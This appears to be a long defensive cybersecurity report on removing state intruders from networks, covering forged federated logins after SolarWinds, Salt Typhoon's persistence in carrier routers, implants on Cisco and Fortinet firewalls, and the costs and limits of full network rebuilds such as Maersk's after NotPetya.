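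The order in which defenders act matters within the cloud too. An intruder whose own identity provider is still trusted can log in again after defenders revoke every session, and one who still controls an administrator's account can replace a deleted application credential.

Defenders can avoid much of this race by ending the federation trust and letting the cloud handle logins while they clean the office network. Microsoft told SolarWinds victims that this approach gives the highest assurance. Once Microsoft's cloud stops accepting tokens from the office server, nobody can use that server's key to get into the cloud. But employees need a new way to log in, and the organisation has to work out in advance which systems will stop working.

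Microsoft says an organisation can regain control with high confidence even if its investigation is incomplete, but only by severely disrupting its operations. In Microsoft's experience, most organisations choose the less disruptive option of repairing what the investigation found. Their confidence is then limited by how fully the investigation traced the intrusion, which in a case like this depends heavily on login records.

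### Spotting a forged login

Both the identity provider that issues the token and the cloud service that accepts it record a genuine federated login, but only the cloud service records a forged one. Defenders can therefore export the cloud service's login records and look for any that have no match at the identity provider. If Microsoft 365 shows the finance director logging in with a new token at 3.10 a.m., and the AD FS server issued the director no token that night, someone probably forged it.

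CISA lists other signs of forgery. Most organisations issue tokens that last an hour, so one that lasts 24 hours is suspicious. So is one used the instant it was created, because people take a few seconds. A token may also lack the usual details of the second factor. A careful forger can avoid all these mistakes. Creating a matching record is harder, because the intruder would have to get back into the office systems.

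Matching logins against the AD FS server's records also catches tokens from an added identity provider, but not the use of application credentials. Applications don't log in through the AD FS server, so defenders have to check their logins separately.

The method fails if either set of records is missing. According to Mandiant, AD FS does not record successful or failed logins in its security log by default. Without those records, every cloud login would lack a match, so the forged ones would not stand out. On the cloud side, Microsoft kept audit records for 90 days under its standard licences at the time, and for a year under a more expensive one.

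Ninety days of logs was far too little for SolarWinds victims. A victim who began looking on 13 December 2020 could see back only to mid-September, about six months after the first malicious updates. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found that some federal agencies had kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others had kept none. Six agencies said they could not collect enough data to work out what had happened on their networks, according to GAO passages quoted in the House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022).

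Without the records, a defender can't tell whether anyone forged tokens, and the sensible course is to assume that they did.

The federal clean-up was slow. In June 2021, six months after the discovery, CISA was still helping several agencies follow its instructions for removing the intruders. In January 2022, the GAO reported that CISA's work had given "a degree of confidence" that the intruders were gone, but that they might still have undiscovered access to agencies and companies.

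### FoggyWeb and MagicWeb

The same Russian group kept attacking AD FS servers after the SolarWinds clean-ups began. In September 2021 Microsoft described an implant it called FoggyWeb, which the group had been using since at least April. The implant sat on a victim's AD FS server and sent the signing key to the intruders when they requested it. If a defender replaced the key without finding FoggyWeb, the intruders could steal the new one too.

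MagicWeb, which Microsoft described in August 2022, let intruders log in as any user without having the signing key. They replaced one of the AD FS server's program files with an altered version that accepted a certificate of their own, and the real server then issued and signed the token. Replacing the key, even repeatedly, would therefore not have stopped them, and comparing the two sets of login records would have been much less useful. The victim had to find the altered file or rebuild the server from a trusted copy.

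Both implants required administrative control of the AD FS server first.

### The theft of Microsoft's own key

In 2023 intruders stole a signing key from Microsoft itself. Microsoft attributed the theft to a China-based group that it calls Storm-0558. The key was created in 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook.com addresses, but a flaw in how Microsoft's email systems checked tokens let it work for business and government accounts too. In May and June 2023 the group used forged tokens to read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group obtained about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

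The victims could not have prevented this by guarding their own servers or changing their passwords, and only Microsoft could cancel the key. One of them, the State Department, noticed the theft because it had paid for more detailed records of who opened which emails and had written its own alert for unusual access. The alert went off in June, and the department told Microsoft. Victims without those records had no comparable way to detect the theft. After criticism, Microsoft made more of its logs available to customers at no extra cost and doubled the standard retention period to 180 days.

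The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that the US government had set up to study major incidents, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of errors at Microsoft. The company had stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused a large outage, and had not yet built an automatic system. The 2016 key therefore still worked seven years later. Microsoft had also published a theory of how the group got the key and left it uncorrected for months after concluding that part of it lacked evidence. The board found that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had stolen the key.

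Microsoft could cancel the stolen key and move its keys to better-protected systems. But without knowing how the intruder had reached the key, it could not be sure that it had closed the same route.

### Identity footholds since 2025

State intruders still use cloud accounts and applications to keep access. The Russian group behind the SolarWinds intrusion used an old test application in its theft of Microsoft's corporate email, disclosed in January 2024. In March 2025 Microsoft reported that a Chinese group it calls Silk Typhoon, which is separate from Salt Typhoon, had used the same method as the SolarWinds intruders. It added its own passwords to applications that victims had already approved, then used those applications to collect email.

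In February 2025 Microsoft described another campaign, in which a group probably aligned with Russia tricked people into approving its logins. The group then used that access to register its own device in the victim's cloud directory, which gave it a longer-lasting way to log in.

The older advice is still in use. Google Cloud's *Strategy Guide* (2026) recirculated Mandiant's paper on the SolarWinds group this February, with the same warning that no boundary separates office and cloud systems.

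### Whether to keep federation

CISA recommends avoiding federation between office networks and the cloud wherever possible, and Microsoft advises customers to move off AD FS. An organisation without a federation server has no signing key of its own for intruders to steal. Evicting them also takes fewer steps, and a compromise of the office network is less likely to spread to the cloud.

Some organisations keep federation because they want to control how their staff log in, or because their regulators expect them to. Many keep it because they still run older programs that depend on the office directory, and Microsoft acknowledges that replacing these programs can take years.

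They can also point to the 2023 theft, because moving logins to the cloud means relying on the provider's keys, which protect many customers at once and which no customer can inspect or replace. Microsoft says it has statistics showing that cloud identity systems are safer than office ones, but it sells the cloud system. Still, keeping AD FS would not have protected anyone from the 2023 theft, because the forged tokens went straight to Microsoft's email service. An organisation that keeps its email with Microsoft depends on Microsoft's keys either way, and federation gives it a second key to guard. The case for dropping federation is therefore stronger for most such organisations, once their older programs allow it.

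Those that keep it can limit the damage by storing the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs tokens without releasing the key. An intruder who controls the server may still get the module to sign tokens, but can't take the key away, so removing them from the server ends the forgery. Microsoft also recommends restricting the trust to the users who need it and having the cloud check the second factor itself, so that a forged token alone is not enough to log in.

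## Cleaning routers, firewalls and firmware: Salt Typhoon

After an organisation replaces its stolen keys and passwords, an intruder who still controls the routers that carry the new ones can steal those too. Salt Typhoon worked mainly in routers, which are harder to clean than laptops or servers.

Most routers and firewalls, like the appliances on which intruders installed BRICKSTORM, cannot run security software and keep few logs. Many run for years without a restart, because restarting one interrupts everyone whose traffic passes through it. Owners put off updates for the same reason. An implant that exists only in a device's memory can last until the next restart.

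### How Salt Typhoon worked inside the carriers

Most of the public detail comes from two accounts. Cisco Talos, the threat research arm of the equipment maker Cisco, published one in February 2025. NSA, CISA, FBI and agencies from 12 other countries published the other that August.

Talos and the August advisory differ on how the intruders got in. Talos found that they had used valid, stolen logins in every case it investigated except one, where they had probably exploited a Cisco flaw known since 2018. It found no evidence for reports that they were using three other Cisco flaws. The August advisory lists two of those three as exploited, along with flaws in products from Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. Cisco has an interest in findings that clear its software, but the agencies also had more evidence, including investigations in several countries through July 2025, according to CISA (2025).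 They still describe the original break-ins as a "critical information gap". A carrier that can't tell how the intruders got in has to both fix the flaws and replace the passwords.

Once inside, the intruders mostly changed settings. They added their own addresses to the router's list of those allowed to connect. They created accounts, switched on remote login services at unusual port numbers and added their own keys to existing services. They also built tunnels, which carry one stream of traffic inside another. Carriers use tunnels routinely, so an extra one does not look unusual.

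Some Cisco devices contain a small, separate Linux system where administrators can run scripts. The intruders worked there because the router's ordinary log does not record activity inside it, and in many cases they switched the Linux system off when they finished. They also cleared other logs, and they got past the access rules on other devices by changing the address from which a compromised switch appeared to connect.

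Their most useful method for spreading was capturing administrators' logins. Routers often rely on a central server to check administrators' passwords, and a secret shared by the router and the server protects the messages between them. The intruders recorded these messages on the routers, and in at least one case the router's settings file held the shared secret in an easily reversible form. With the recording and the file, they could have worked out the passwords on their own computers. They also changed some routers' settings to send login requests to a server they controlled.

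The intruders could copy customers' traffic from the routers, and they also sought subscriber records, network diagrams and lists of suppliers. Axios reported that officials believed most of the people whose call records the intruders took in bulk were in the Washington area. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said the intruders had also copied information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests, which carriers handle through their wiretap systems. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn whom US investigators were watching.

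Talos also saw the intruders use one carrier's device to attack another's, and in several instances the first carrier seemed to serve only as a way to reach the second. The intruders may therefore have a foothold even in a company that is of no interest to Chinese intelligence. If a carrier cleans its own routers but has a private link to one that has not, the intruders can use that link to get back in. Talos found that the intruders had kept access to one network for more than three years.

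The agencies advise victims to find the full extent of the intrusion before removing all the footholds at once. They also warn that a clean-up at one company may prompt the intruders to hide their access at others. Coordinating the clean-ups would help, but the FBI's Michael Machtinger estimated in CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026) that the intrusions had affected more than 80 countries.

### Four depths of persistence

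The right way to clean a network device depends on how deep the intruder's foothold is. An intruder may have footholds at several depths on the same device.

| Foothold | How to find it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed setting | Compare the device's settings with a trusted copy | Restore the trusted settings |
| Altered operating system | Compare the software's fingerprints with the manufacturer's | Erase the device and reload its software |
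| Altered start-up firmware | Use a hardware check, or have experts examine the firmware | Replace the device, unless a hardware check can confirm a repair |
| Stolen secret shared by many devices | Work out which secrets the intruder could have read | Replace the secret everywhere it works |

Most of the footholds that Talos and the agencies describe in the Salt Typhoon campaign were changed settings and stolen secrets. Each is easy to fix once someone finds it, but it is hard to find them all.

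The agencies tell defenders to look for changed settings by collecting the current settings from every network device and comparing them with the latest authorised version. This check will miss a change if the company made its authorised version by downloading a router's settings after the intruder had altered them, because the two will match. Talos therefore advises companies to keep the master copy in a central place and send it out to the devices, and never to treat a device's own copy as correct.

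The central copy of router settings also needs protection, because an intruder who could edit it could make the comparison useless. Salt Typhoon sometimes used the accounts of systems that archive these settings to get into other devices, and it used victims' own monitoring tools to watch for changes. The intruders may also have reversed some changes after using them, so a comparison made today can miss a setting that was there last month. In an old network, many mismatches will be changes that staff made but never recorded, and someone has to explain each one.

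Defenders can find an altered operating system by comparing its fingerprints with the manufacturer's, as in CISA's SolarWinds sequence. A fingerprint is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Defenders need to check both the copy on disk and the one running in memory, because an implant can run in memory while the files on disk remain unaltered. Relying on the device's own output is unwise. In attacks on Cisco firewalls in 2025, intruders intercepted administrators' commands and deliberately crashed devices to prevent diagnosis. Investigators get better evidence by copying the memory and examining it elsewhere.

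Start-up firmware is the program that runs first when a device is switched on and loads the operating system. If an intruder has altered it, it can reinfect every fresh copy of the operating system. Newer devices often have Secure Boot, in which a trusted component checks that the start-up software is genuine before letting it run. A device without such a check is a poor candidate for repair, because the owner has to trust firmware that may be compromised. Replacing the device is expensive, but it ensures that any altered firmware is gone.

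A stolen password or key can still work after staff replace a router. Companies often put the same password or key in many routers so that one management system can reach them all. An intruder who reads one router's settings can then get into the others, and into a replacement router if staff load the old settings onto it. Defenders have to change the password or key on every device and on the management system, and any device they miss may lose contact with the system or stay open to the intruder. Many of the devices Salt Typhoon compromised used widely known default passwords for their management service, so the intruder did not need to steal them.

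### Cisco firewalls that stayed infected after updates

In May 2025, government agencies asked Cisco to help investigate attacks on its ASA firewalls, which many organisations also use as VPN gateways. Cisco linked them to ArcaneDoor, an espionage campaign it had reported in early 2024. It attributes the attacks to a group it calls UAT-4356, not to Salt Typhoon. Neither Cisco nor CISA has named the country responsible, although researchers at Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed devices, found evidence pointing to China.

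The intruders exploited flaws that had no fix at the time. On some older models they also altered the start-up firmware, so their access survived restarts and software updates. Cisco released fixes on 25 September 2025, and CISA issued an emergency directive to federal agencies the same day.

The directive, CISA's *ED 25-03*, gave agencies until the end of the next day to copy the memory of every internet-facing ASA hardware firewall and send the copies in for analysis. If CISA found a compromise, the agency had to disconnect the firewall immediately but leave it switched on to preserve the evidence in its memory. Agencies also had to permanently disconnect any models whose support was ending by 30 September, with an exception for critical needs. They could keep newer models if they updated them.

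At that point, the newer models seemed safe. Cisco (2025) had seen altered start-up firmware only on models without Secure Boot, and its new software would detect and remove the alteration. Cisco had no evidence that intruders had compromised the newer Firepower models, and was highly confident that updating would break the attack. CISA noted that Secure Boot on those models would detect the firmware change.

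Some owners had not installed the right update. Ward's *Urgent Advisory*, a notice from the security company Centripetal, says checks found that some devices reported by their owners as patched were still running vulnerable versions. CISA issued further guidance in November 2025.

A more serious problem emerged on 23 April 2026, when CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre disclosed that an implant called Firestarter had survived the fixes installed on a US federal agency's Firepower firewall. According to CyberScoop's *US, UK agencies warn hackers were hiding on Cisco firewalls*, the intruders installed another implant, Line Viper, before the fixes and used it to obtain settings, passwords and encryption keys. They added Firestarter shortly afterwards. It remained after the agency updated the firewall, and in March 2026 the intruders used it to reinstall Line Viper. CISA eventually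 found Firestarter by noticing suspicious connections on the network.

The intruders still had a foothold that defenders had missed and, as CISA (2026) pointed out, did not have to exploit the flaws again. Cisco may have been right that the update would stop new break-ins, but it did not evict an intruder already inside.

According to Cisco Talos, when the firewall received an ordinary restart command, the Firestarter implant saved a copy of itself and added that copy to the list of programs that run at start-up. After the restart, it restored the original list and deleted the copy, so a defender who inspected the disk between restarts might see little. Pulling out the power cord cleared the implant because it had no time to save itself.

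Secure Boot did not prevent this. Firestarter persisted in the firewall's operating system, not in the start-up firmware that CISA had expected Secure Boot to protect. A hardware check provides good evidence about the software it examines, but an intruder can still use a part of the device the check does not cover.

In response, FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, told providers to unplug firewalls by 29 April, even those with no sign of compromise, because a restart was not enough. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that federal agencies had until 30 April to do the same.

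Cisco (2026) instead recommends erasing a suspect firewall and reinstalling its software. It treats unplugging as a temporary measure because a sudden loss of power can damage the disk. An organisation can unplug all its firewalls within days, which is a reasonable precaution because the check for Firestarter may miss a version with a different name. It can then take the extra time to erase and reinstall the ones it suspects. Defenders should copy a firewall's memory before doing either.

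The secrets that Line Viper obtained remain valid after a firewall is unplugged or its software is reinstalled. Cisco tells owners of a compromised firewall to distrust all its settings and replace its passwords, certificates and keys. Loading the old settings onto a clean firewall would undo part of the repair, as happened to some owners of Barracuda's email gateways.

### Fortinet devices that remained readable

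Fortinet, another firewall maker, disclosed a simpler case in April 2025. Intruders had used three known flaws to get into its FortiGate devices, then left a link in a folder that holds language files for the VPN service. Anyone who knew where to find the link could use it to read the device's files without logging in. Fortinet's patches closed the flaws but did not remove the link.

Mankowski (2025), in *Multiple FortiGate devices compromised with a persistent read-only access*, reports several thousand affected devices worldwide. Up to 840 were in Austria, where the national response team CERT.at had been warning operators since February. The attacks may have begun as early as 2023, so an intruder could have been able to read files on a device for about two years even if its owner patched promptly.

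The link gave the intruders read-only access, but the files they could read included the device's full settings, which may contain passwords and keys. CISA's *Fortinet Releases Advisory on New Post-Exploitation Technique for Known Vulnerabilities* (2025) therefore told owners to install the new software that removed the link, and also to review their settings and reset any exposed credentials. Installing the software alone would have left the intruders with any passwords they had already taken.

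Stolen credentials can stay useful for a long time. In June 2026 CISA warned of activity it called FortiBleed, which involved leaked credentials for about 74,000 Fortinet devices. Fortinet found that attackers were reusing credentials from earlier incidents and guessing weak passwords, according to Ascend's *Reported Credential Compromise of FortiGate Devices* (2026). CISA has not attributed FortiBleed to a state, but a state intruder could use the same passwords. CISA told affected owners to end all active sessions and reset their credentials.

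Resetting credentials may not be enough if someone has already used them to get in. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Credential Compromise of FortiGate Devices ("FortiBleed")* recommends checking for unfamiliar accounts, some of which have names that look like those of Fortinet support staff. It also suggests considering a factory reset.

An update can also fail to fix the flaw it targets. In December 2025, California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC) identified two Fortinet flaws that let attackers bypass a login check. Its *Fortinet Authentication Bypass Cyber Advisory* reports that nearly a month later, attackers were still getting into administrator accounts and stealing settings, which suggested that the patch did not work. If a defender relied on that patch, attackers could get back in through the same flaw even after the defender had removed every foothold.

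### Why carriers are harder to clean

A federal agency can list its firewalls and unplug them within a week, but a large telephone company may not have an accurate list. Carriers have grown for decades by buying other carriers, and each purchase brought its own routers, login systems and unpatched flaws. CyberScoop reports that the resulting networks range from copper wires to the latest mobile equipment. A carrier may have a trusted copy of the settings for only some parts of its network, and the people who could explain an odd setting may have left when their company was sold.

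Old equipment makes each of the four remedies harder. It may lack Secure Boot or support only weak ways of storing passwords, and its manufacturer may no longer provide updates or fingerprints. Replacing it can require moving customers to a different system first, so a carrier may keep a router it knows it cannot check properly. Talos recommends patching or retiring old devices even if they carry no traffic, because an intruder can use them to reach more important ones.

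Ordinary security tools are also poorly suited to mobile networks. Kevin Butler and colleagues at the University of Florida had to build their own system to test 4G and 5G core network software. They found more than a hundred exploitable flaws. Most could disrupt service, and a few could give an attacker remote access. Some of the software had no identifiable maintainer. One student on the team, Nathaniel Bennett, spent months contacting those responsible and ended up writing most of the patches. Nobody has reported Salt Typhoon using these flaws, but an intruder who found one could use it against a carrier that had already evicted the group.

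Investigators may also need to examine tens of thousands of machines at a single carrier. Gentry Lane, whose company sells a tool that automates this work, told CyberScoop that such tools are new and not widely available. Silas Cutler of Censys said there were too few confirmed indicators of compromise to hunt for Salt Typhoon reliably. The August 2025 advisory lists dozens of internet addresses and the fingerprints of several tools, but some of the addresses date from 2021 and the intruders may have abandoned them. A search for those indicators would also miss an altered access rule that uses a new address.

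Carriers have to stay online and clean their networks one section at a time, which makes it very hard to follow the agencies' advice to remove every foothold simultaneously. A carrier can prepare changes in advance and apply many of them in one night, but it can't physically replace thousands of devices that quickly.

Progress on the easier task of taking vulnerable types of equipment off the public internet has also been slow. In April 2025 Censys found more than 200,000 internet-exposed devices of four types that Salt Typhoon was known or thought to have targeted. Most were in the United States, and the number had fallen by only 25% since October 2024. OffSeq's *The Persistent Threat of Salt Typhoon* shows a rise in exposure for one of the four types, the web interface on some Cisco routers and switches. The August advisory lists flaws in that interface among those the intruders exploited.

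The Censys figure covers devices belonging to all kinds of owners, not just carriers, and some of them may be fully patched. It is therefore better evidence of how slowly owners close possible entry points than of how many intruders remain. Even if a carrier took all its exposed devices off the public internet, an intruder could still be using a tunnel from another carrier's network.

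## Rebuilding a network from scratch: methods, costs and limits

Defenders can replace a machine they cannot check, and a rebuild does this for a whole network, or at least for the part that controls the rest. Defenders set up a new directory and new administrators' machines separately from the old network, then check users, data and applications before moving them across. This can remove footholds that nobody has found, but it is expensive, and anything moved across can carry a foothold with it.

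### How a rebuild works

*Managing the Remediation*, a guide from France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, begins with a "trusted core". This is the part of the network, including the directory, the virtual-machine managers and the administrators' machines, whose compromise would put everything else in doubt. ANSSI advises keeping it small because every product inside it must be secured. For example, if a security tool can control the core's servers, the console that manages the tool has to be in the core too.

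Defenders build a new core out of the intruder's reach, which can take days or weeks, and then switch to it within a few hours. A slower switch would give the intruder time to break into the new core. Defenders then inspect or replace the rest of the network, usually one section at a time. ANSSI warns that the switch can cause faults for several weeks, for instance in old scripts that depend on particular accounts.

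The directory is the hardest part. Its domain controllers all hold copies of one database, so reinstalling them does not necessarily clean it. If an intruder has given an ordinary account an administrator's rights, a new controller will copy that change from the others, as Microsoft's *Planning for Compromise* points out. Defenders can deal with this in several ways:

- They can replace the controllers one at a time while the directory keeps running. Nobody loses service, but the intruder may get into the new controllers as they start up.
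- They can copy the database to one isolated controller, clean it there, and copy the result to new controllers. This interrupts service. ANSSI's *Remediation of Active Directory Tier 0* says that an old controller and its replacement must never run at the same time.
- They can start an empty directory and create every account again. This leaves the intruder's changes behind, but also everyone's permissions.

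The last option requires someone to correct permissions everywhere. Files and mailboxes identify the people allowed to open them by a number that the old directory issued, and a recreated account has a new number. ANSSI recommends this option only for small or tightly controlled systems.

Microsoft is more sceptical about cleaning the old directory. It argues that a compromised directory can never be fully trusted again unless its owner has a known good backup or a record of every change the intruder made. To limit the work, it suggests building a small new directory for the most important users and systems. The old directory may accept logins from the new one, but not the other way round. Defenders should install a fresh copy of each application on a new server and copy over only its data. They leave behind any application they cannot reinstall.

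A stolen backup key strengthens the case for a new directory. Windows encrypts the passwords and private keys that people save on their computers, and the directory holds a backup key that can unlock them all. Brown explains in *Critical Confusion* that Windows creates this key once, when the owner sets up the domain, and that Microsoft supports no way to change it. Microsoft therefore advises victims whose key is stolen to move to a new domain. Brown expects the move to take several days for a simple domain and several weeks or longer for a complicated one.

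The key is in the database that Volt Typhoon copied from its victims, and resetting every password does not change the key. Brown suggests that victims of a skilled intruder who reached a domain controller consider assuming that the key was stolen. Building a new domain does not undo the theft, because the intruder can still unlock any encrypted files they have already copied. Defenders also have to replace the passwords and private keys in those files.

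### Cleaning in place or rebuilding

| Approach | Time | Disruption | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the existing machines | Shortest, if it works | Lowest at first | Depends on finding every foothold |
| Rebuild the core, then clean or replace the rest in sections | Days or weeks to prepare, hours to switch, often months to finish | An outage, then weeks of faults | High for the core, lower for sections still waiting |
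| Build everything new | Months, often more than a year | Highest | Highest, but limited by what moves across |

CISA's sequence for SolarWinds victims falls between the first two, because it keeps the directory but erases the computers that the intruder altered.

ANSSI recommends cleaning the core in place only when defenders are very confident that they have found every foothold. Otherwise the intruder may return and force them to start again. ANSSI says this cycle can last months or even years, exhausting the defenders while requiring little effort from the intruder. For example, the State Department tried repeatedly to clear its email system in 2014 and 2015.

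A failed clean-up can therefore cost more than a rebuild. ANSSI's *The Keys to Decision-Making* (2023) illustrates this with graphs in which a quick restoration is cheap at first but becomes expensive after repeated intrusions. The graphs show a general pattern rather than measured costs, so a victim cannot use them to estimate how much a rebuild would save.

A victim with poor logs has more reason to rebuild than one who can trace everything the intruder did, because its clean-up is more likely to fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that cleaning costs 1, a rebuild costs 4, and a missed foothold causes a further loss of 5 before defenders discover it and rebuild anyway. If the clean-up has a 20% chance of failing, its expected cost is 1 + 0.2 × (5 + 4), or 2.8, so cleaning is the better choice. At 40% the expected cost is 4.6, so rebuilding is better, assuming the rebuild works. The two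 options break even at a one-in-three chance of failure.

### Maersk, 2017

Most of the best-known rebuilds followed destructive attacks. On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through hijacked updates to M.E.Doc, accounting software used by companies doing business in Ukraine. The United States and Britain blame Russia's military. The malware hit the Danish shipping company Maersk, which ran M.E.Doc on a server. An administrator with authority over the company's whole directory had logged in to that server the day before, and NotPetya stole the credentials. It infected 55,000 computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, according to Adam Banks, then Maersk's head of technology, quoted in Computer Weekly.

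Microsoft found a way to break NotPetya's encryption, but someone would have had to unlock each machine separately. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* reports that Maersk decided this was impractical and rebuilt its Windows systems instead. Maersk's mainframes, Linux machines and central storage had escaped infection, so it could still recover data from backups.

Maersk had no backup of its directory when NotPetya struck. The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History* says that the malware corrupted all of the company's roughly 150 domain controllers except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. The controllers held copies of the same database, which protects a company when one controller fails but not when malware destroys them all at once.

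Banks instead places the surviving controller in Lagos, Nigeria, and says that the company's jet collected the drive. Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in Wired may explain the difference. He writes that an employee from the Ghana office carried the drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew with it to London. In every account, one offline machine held the copy Maersk needed to restore its directory.

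The company retrieved that copy and designed a more secure version of its Windows installation in the first three days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*. It reopened its key applications on 3 July (Smith, 2017, *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack*). Restoring the directory took nine days.

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, as quoted in ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. That is hard to reconcile with Banks's timeline, in which Maersk built 2,000 laptops between the fourth and ninth days. According to Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation*, an account by one of the contractors, rebuilding everything took five weeks. Snabe's ten-day figure probably fits the return of essential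 services better than the full rebuild.

According to Supply Chain Dive, Snabe said the work would normally take at least six months, and that Maersk's volumes fell by 20% while it operated with almost no IT. Maersk needed a great deal of outside help to work so fast. Banks recalled 10,000 extra people from Deloitte and IBM, although Deloitte mentions just over 130 of its own staff.

In August 2017, Maersk (2017) estimated the damage at $200–300 million. Its annual report narrowed this to $250–300 million, according to FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*. That is roughly $5,100–6,100 for each of the 49,000 servers and PCs in Snabe's count. The figure includes lost business, so it is not what Maersk paid per computer. Many of the "new" PCs may also have been old ones with newly installed software.

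### Other rebuilds

| Victim | Machines affected | Time | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco, 2012 | About 30,000 PCs | 11 days for the main internal services | No total |
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | 3,262 PCs and 837 servers | More than two months for some finance systems | $41 million for investigation and repair |
| German Bundestag, 2015 | Parts of the parliamentary network | Four days offline, three months after discovery | No total |
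| Merck, 2017 | More than 40,000 | Bulk drug production still stopped after a month | $1.4 billion, as claimed from insurers |
| Stryker, 2026 | Thousands of devices | About a month | No total |

Malware called Shamoon wiped office computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, in an attack that US officials blamed on Iran. Aramco said it had restored its main internal services by 26 August 2012, and that oil production had continued because it ran on separate systems. Chris Kubecka, a consultant the company hired afterwards, told CNN in 2015 that it had bought 50,000 hard drives at once and taken five months to restore its network fully. As at Maersk, Aramco seems to have restored essential services first and the rest over the following months.

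The machine count for Sony Pictures, the film studio, comes from a 2015 investigation by Fortune, and the cost from Sony's own accounts. The FBI blamed North Korea for the attack. Sony's $41 million is about $10,000 for each wiped machine, excluding lost business. Merck, a US drug company that NotPetya hit on the same day as Maersk, claimed about $35,000 per machine, mainly because it could not make or sell some of its products. The number of computers rebuilt is therefore a poor guide to the total cost.

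The most recent case involved Stryker, a US maker of medical equipment. On 11 March 2026, attackers wiped thousands of staff devices by abusing Microsoft Intune, the system used to manage them, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Handala, a group that researchers link to Iran, claimed responsibility. Manufacturing, shipping and ordering stopped across the company, and shipping problems delayed some medical procedures, according to MedTech Dive.

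Stryker had restored its operations by 10 April and expected no material effect on its full-year forecast, according to *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* (Whooley, 2026). Stryker later reported a material effect on its first-quarter earnings. Both statements may be right, because a company can recover some delayed sales later in the year.

The Bundestag is the only case in the table in which the intruders were spies. Germany attributes the attack to Russia's GRU. Early press reports said the parliament would have to abandon its entire network. In June 2015 its president, Norbert Lammert, told members that it needed to rebuild parts of the system but not replace the hardware. The parliament took the network offline from 20 to 24 August for the rebuild.

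### Working systems and trustworthy systems

After the destructive attack on Maersk, staff could see that their computers had stopped working, and they could check that a rebuilt one worked by using it. A spying victim's computers work normally both before and after a rebuild. The rebuild has succeeded only if it has shut the intruder out, and staff can't check that just by using the computers.

The difference also affects the cost. NotPetya had already stopped Maersk's business, so the company did not have to shut down anything that still worked in order to rebuild. A spy's victim has to choose to interrupt operations that still work, and its managers may reasonably ask why they should lose a week's revenue to remove a foothold that nobody has seen. The Bundestag spent three months preparing for its four days offline.

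A directory backup that gets a company working again may not evict a spy, because it can restore the spy's access too. Maersk could recover from NotPetya using its surviving domain controller because it held nearly the same database as the controllers that had been destroyed. If a spy had secretly added an administrator to that database a year earlier, Maersk would have restored that account along with everything else. There is no public evidence that this happened.

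Destructive attackers can leave footholds too. The attackers at Stryker used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, so restoring the wiped devices would not by itself show how they got in. A NotPetya victim that reinstalled M.E.Doc before its maker had secured the updates could have let the attackers back in. ANSSI makes rebuilding a main objective after sabotage, but after espionage it treats rebuilding mainly as a way to support removing the intruder.

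### What a rebuild carries over

Even the most thorough rebuild keeps the organisation's data, its people and most of its suppliers, and intruders can regain access through any of them.

| What moves across | How it could bring back a foothold | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data and documents | Documents may contain small programs, and settings files may contain the intruder's changes | Move plain data, and write settings afresh |
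| Backups | They may date from after the break-in | Take data from them, but reinstall the programs |
| Source code | The intruder may have altered the code or the system that builds it | Review changes and build the software on new machines |
| Supplier connections | The intruder may be inside the supplier | Reconnect after the supplier has checked its own network |
| Firmware | It survives when defenders erase the disk | Use new hardware or a hardware check |
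| Reused passwords | Staff may choose an old password again, or one like it | Issue random passwords or physical security keys |
| Staff phones and home computers | They may hold saved passwords or live logins | End all sessions and enrol each device again |

Several of these have already caused trouble, including the old settings on Barracuda's replacement gateways and the infected firewall at an IT supplier in the BRICKSTORM case. A developer that moved its source code to a new network but kept its old build system could be compromised as SolarWinds was, by intruders adding their code during the build.

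Choosing which backup to restore is hard. ANSSI notes that recent data may contain changes an intruder made to keep access, while older data is less useful and takes more work to update. To choose safely, the victim has to know when the break-in happened. Intruders using BRICKSTORM stayed undetected for more than a year on average, so a victim that restored a whole machine from a backup made a year before the discovery could restore the implant too. If the logs do not go back as far as the break-in, the victim cannot be certain that any backup is safe. It is then better to reinstall the programs from the manufacturer and take only the data from the backup.

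Defenders also tend to focus on Windows and Linux computers because they know how to rebuild them. ANSSI warns about older or less familiar equipment, such as printers, cameras, telephones and building controls. It advises defenders to replace or reset routers and firewalls unless they have good evidence the devices are clean.

### Preparing for the next rebuild

The clearest lesson from Maersk was to keep a copy of the directory offline, where malware cannot reach it. According to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*, Andy Powell, who later became the company's security chief, said that taking nine days to restore the directory was "not good enough" and that companies should aim for 24 hours. To protect against spies as well, a company would need several copies of different ages and a record of legitimate changes to compare them with.

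An offline copy is of little use if nobody has practised restoring it. Petri's *Key Strategies for Active Directory Disaster Recovery* says that Microsoft's recovery guide has 29 steps but does not cover how to secure a directory after a hack. A company that sells directory recovery products sponsored the article, but the gap is real. According to ANSSI, most recovery plans also assume that no intruder is active in the network while staff carry them out.

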